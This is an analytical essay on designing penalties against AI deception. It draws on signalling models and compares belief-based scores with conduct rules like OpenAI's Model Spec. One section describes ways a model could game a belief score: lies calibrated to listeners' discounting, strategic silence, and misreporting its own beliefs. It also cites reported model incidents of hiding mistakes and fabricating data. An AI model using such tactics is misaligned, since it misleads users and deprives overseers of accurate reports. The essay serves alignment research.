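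### A fine for breaking the listener's expectations

In Eilat and Neeman's model, the penalty is a constant, $\alpha$, times the distance between the belief the message induced and the belief the expected message would have induced. The prosecutor's penalty therefore differs between the two models. If he knows a defendant is innocent but follows his policy and says "guilty", the judge's credence in guilt becomes 0.5. He receives no penalty in Eilat and Neeman's model, because the judge expects him to say this about some innocent people. He would be penalised for deception in Bertomeu and Cheynel's model, because the gap between her belief and his is 0.5.

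Eilat and Neeman's cost can still make a speaker more informative. Suppose a quantity is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the speaker wants the listener's estimate to be 0.1 above the truth. The speaker can then only say which range the quantity falls in, because the listener wouldn't believe anything more precise. These are the results under the best equilibrium for the speaker:

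| Cost of deceiving, $\alpha$ | Number of ranges | Listener's average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.10 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.18 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.20 or more | The speaker reveals the exact value | 0 |

A listener who hears nothing has an average squared error of 0.083. The penalty has the same effect as reducing the speaker's bias by $\alpha/2$, so the speaker can reveal everything once $\alpha$ is at least twice the bias.

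Whether a higher penalty helps the listener depends on how far the speaker's and listener's interests conflict. In the earlier prosecutor example, a moderate penalty was better for the listener than a prohibitive one. By contrast, a speaker whose payoff is the square of the listener's credence would like to reveal everything, and can do so if $\alpha$ is at least 1. If $\alpha$ is only 0.8, the favourable message can't raise the listener's credence above 0.8 without tempting the speaker to misuse it. With a prior of 0.3, the listener's average Brier loss is then 0.06 instead of zero.

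As a rule for AI systems, this penalty has a serious weakness. Once people expect a system to exaggerate, it can exaggerate by the expected amount without being penalised. A system that says the same thing whatever the truth also avoids the penalty. An enforcer would still need to know the true state to work out which message the listener should have received.

Eilat and Neeman suggest that the penalty in this model could represent the discomfort a conscientious speaker feels about misleading someone, so it doesn't need to come from an enforcer. Such a speaker knows when they have misled someone, even if nobody else can check.

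### Scoring well without being honest

Abdulhai and colleagues found that training can lower a belief score with simulated buyers. Constantin (2026) reports in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* that OpenAI disclosed six cases of its models hiding mistakes and making up data. Neither finding shows that a model has gamed a belief score, so the tactics below are inferred from how such a score works.

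A speaker could learn to send messages that inform the simulated listener but mislead a human. Suppose a seller in training mentions the dry summer mostly when the basement is wet, and the simulated buyer has learned this. The remark lowers that buyer's credence in a dry basement from 0.6 to 0.3. If the basement is wet, the buyer's Brier loss falls by 0.27, so the seller gets a reward. But when a human buyer who has never met this seller hears the remark, their credence rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and their loss rises by 0.28.

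Bertomeu and Cheynel's model contains an extreme version of this problem. In the last row of the first table, applicants exaggerate by an average of 9.10, and the employer subtracts that amount. An employer who took the same messages literally would have an average squared error of about 83, compared with 1 for an employer who heard nothing. A credulous employer in the model who keeps adjusting to what applicants do will eventually interpret them correctly, but someone who asks an AI system a single question has no chance to adjust.

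The speaker could also say false things that leave the listener close to the truth, such as telling the patient who ignores base rates that a positive test was negative. Or suppose buyers subtract a fifth from any floor area a seller states. If the seller of a 1,000-square-foot house says it has 1,250, buyers will believe the correct figure and the lie will get a perfect score. A seller who told the truth would be penalised, because buyers would believe 800. But a lender who later reads the false listing and believes it will overestimate the area by 250 square feet.

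The speaker might instead fall silent. If the baseline is the listener's prior and silence doesn't change it, saying nothing is always free. This is especially tempting if the developer penalises harm but gives no credit for help. Say a speaker is rightly 70 percent confident that a basement is dry, and can raise a buyer's credence from 0.5 to 0.7. If the basement is dry, the buyer's Brier loss falls by 0.16, and if it is wet, the loss rises by 0.24. The speaker expects a change of

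$$0.7\times(-0.16)+0.3\times 0.24=-0.04$$

so speaking helps. But if only increases in loss count, the speaker expects a penalty of 0.072 for speaking and zero for silence. To encourage useful but uncertain advice, the score has to credit improvements as well as penalise harm.

Even a speaker who gets this credit may not want to talk if the penalties are large. Applicants lose something on average in every row of the first table, and they gain nothing overall in return, because a correct employer's estimates average out to the truth. Bertomeu and Cheynel think that a speaker facing very large penalties would probably refuse to communicate if it could. For an AI system, that would mean refusing to answer questions or giving answers too vague to change anyone's mind.

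If the score covers the whole conversation, a speaker gets no extra credit for misleading a listener and then correcting the error. Suppose a basement is wet, and a seller raises a buyer's probability that it is dry from 0.6 to 0.9, then lowers it to 0.1. The first step adds 0.45 to the Brier loss and the second subtracts 0.80. The total change is −0.35, the same as going straight from 0.6 to 0.1. The speaker does get extra credit if the developer rewards each helpful message and ignores the harmful ones.

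Penalising speaker-expected harm instead would remove the penalty for honest mistakes, but it would give speakers another way to cheat. If the developer finds out what the speaker believes by asking it, the speaker can claim to hold the same belief it gave the listener, which makes the measured gap between their beliefs zero.

### The case for rules about conduct

The main alternative is to tell the speaker how to behave and leave the listener's beliefs out of the score. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. One of the values is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being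 truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

These are all facts about the speaker. A developer can sometimes check them without modelling a listener, for example by comparing a model's account of its work with a log of what it did. If the model made up data, it has broken the rule whether or not anyone believed the data. The rule also requires the same honesty towards a suspicious buyer and a trusting one, so the speaker can't excuse a lie by saying the buyer would doubt it.

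Such a rule can apply where nobody knows the truth. A model can't be sure that a forecast for 2050 is right, but it can report how confident it is. Checking whether that report is accurate still requires some evidence about what the model believes.

A speaker that follows rules about conduct may also show listeners more respect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". According to the passage, the model should help people reflect, and should not treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide as a decision they have already made. A similar objection applies to a speaker that aims only to give listeners accurate credences, because it would choose whatever words produced those credences, even if the words gave listeners no good reason to hold them. People usually want reasons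 they can examine, particularly when the speaker might be wrong.

A rule against only false statements would miss a seller who mentions the dry summer to hide the winter flooding. The seller keeps to the letter of an honesty rule but breaks its spirit. Mowshowitz reports that, under the Spec, models should follow both the letter and the spirit of their instructions, and the quoted passage extends this approach to the Spec's own instructions.

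Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and contrasts it with the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, which emphasises character and virtue. If training for character succeeds, it avoids much of the trouble with penalties. A speaker that cares about not misleading people has no reason to look for messages that fool a simulated listener. Like Eilat and Neeman's conscientious speaker, it also remains reluctant to deceive in conversations that nobody can check. This seems to me the best argument against relying on a score, because a conscience can still work where a penalty fails because the enforcer can't find out the truth.

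It is hard to know whether the training has succeeded. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Rules can also be hard to apply in the cases where people most need them. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do when the principles conflict. Selective emphasis is often a hard case, because every summary leaves something out. Someone still has to decide which omissions mislead, and the effect on readers' beliefs is good evidence about that.

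### Using a rule and a score together

Bertomeu and Cheynel's results support penalising both lying and deception, with some tolerance for untruths that mislead nobody. That tolerance makes sense in their model because the listener corrects for exaggeration. It is riskier for an AI system that talks to millions of people, some of whom will take exaggeration literally.

A developer could instead apply the rule first, then use the score to choose among the messages the rule allows. The seller can't claim 1,250 square feet, but can say the house has 1,000 and show the buyers a surveyor's measurement, so that they have no reason to discount the figure. A seller who mentions the winter flooding also scores better than one who mentions only the dry summer.

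Under a strict rule against false statements, language models could probably inform listeners better than the table suggests, at least when the listener has time to read an explanation and is willing to believe it. In the model, an able applicant with poor grades can send only a single number, so the applicant can correct the misleading record only by reporting a different number. A language model can report the grades accurately and then explain why they understate the applicant's ability.

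The developer also has to decide whether to train on the score or only test with it. Training on it puts more pressure on the model to find the tactics described above. It is safer to train the model to follow the rule against falsehoods, then measure belief harm in human listeners who took no part in the training. If the model follows the rule but its listeners end up further from the truth, the evaluator should look for selective emphasis or something the listeners misread. If the model breaks the rule and its listeners' beliefs still improve, the evaluator has found a lie that the score alone would have missed.

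Testing doesn't remove the pressure entirely. A developer who tests 50 versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest score may choose a version that happens to suit the listeners and questions in the test. Retesting it on new listeners and questions would show how much of its advantage was real.
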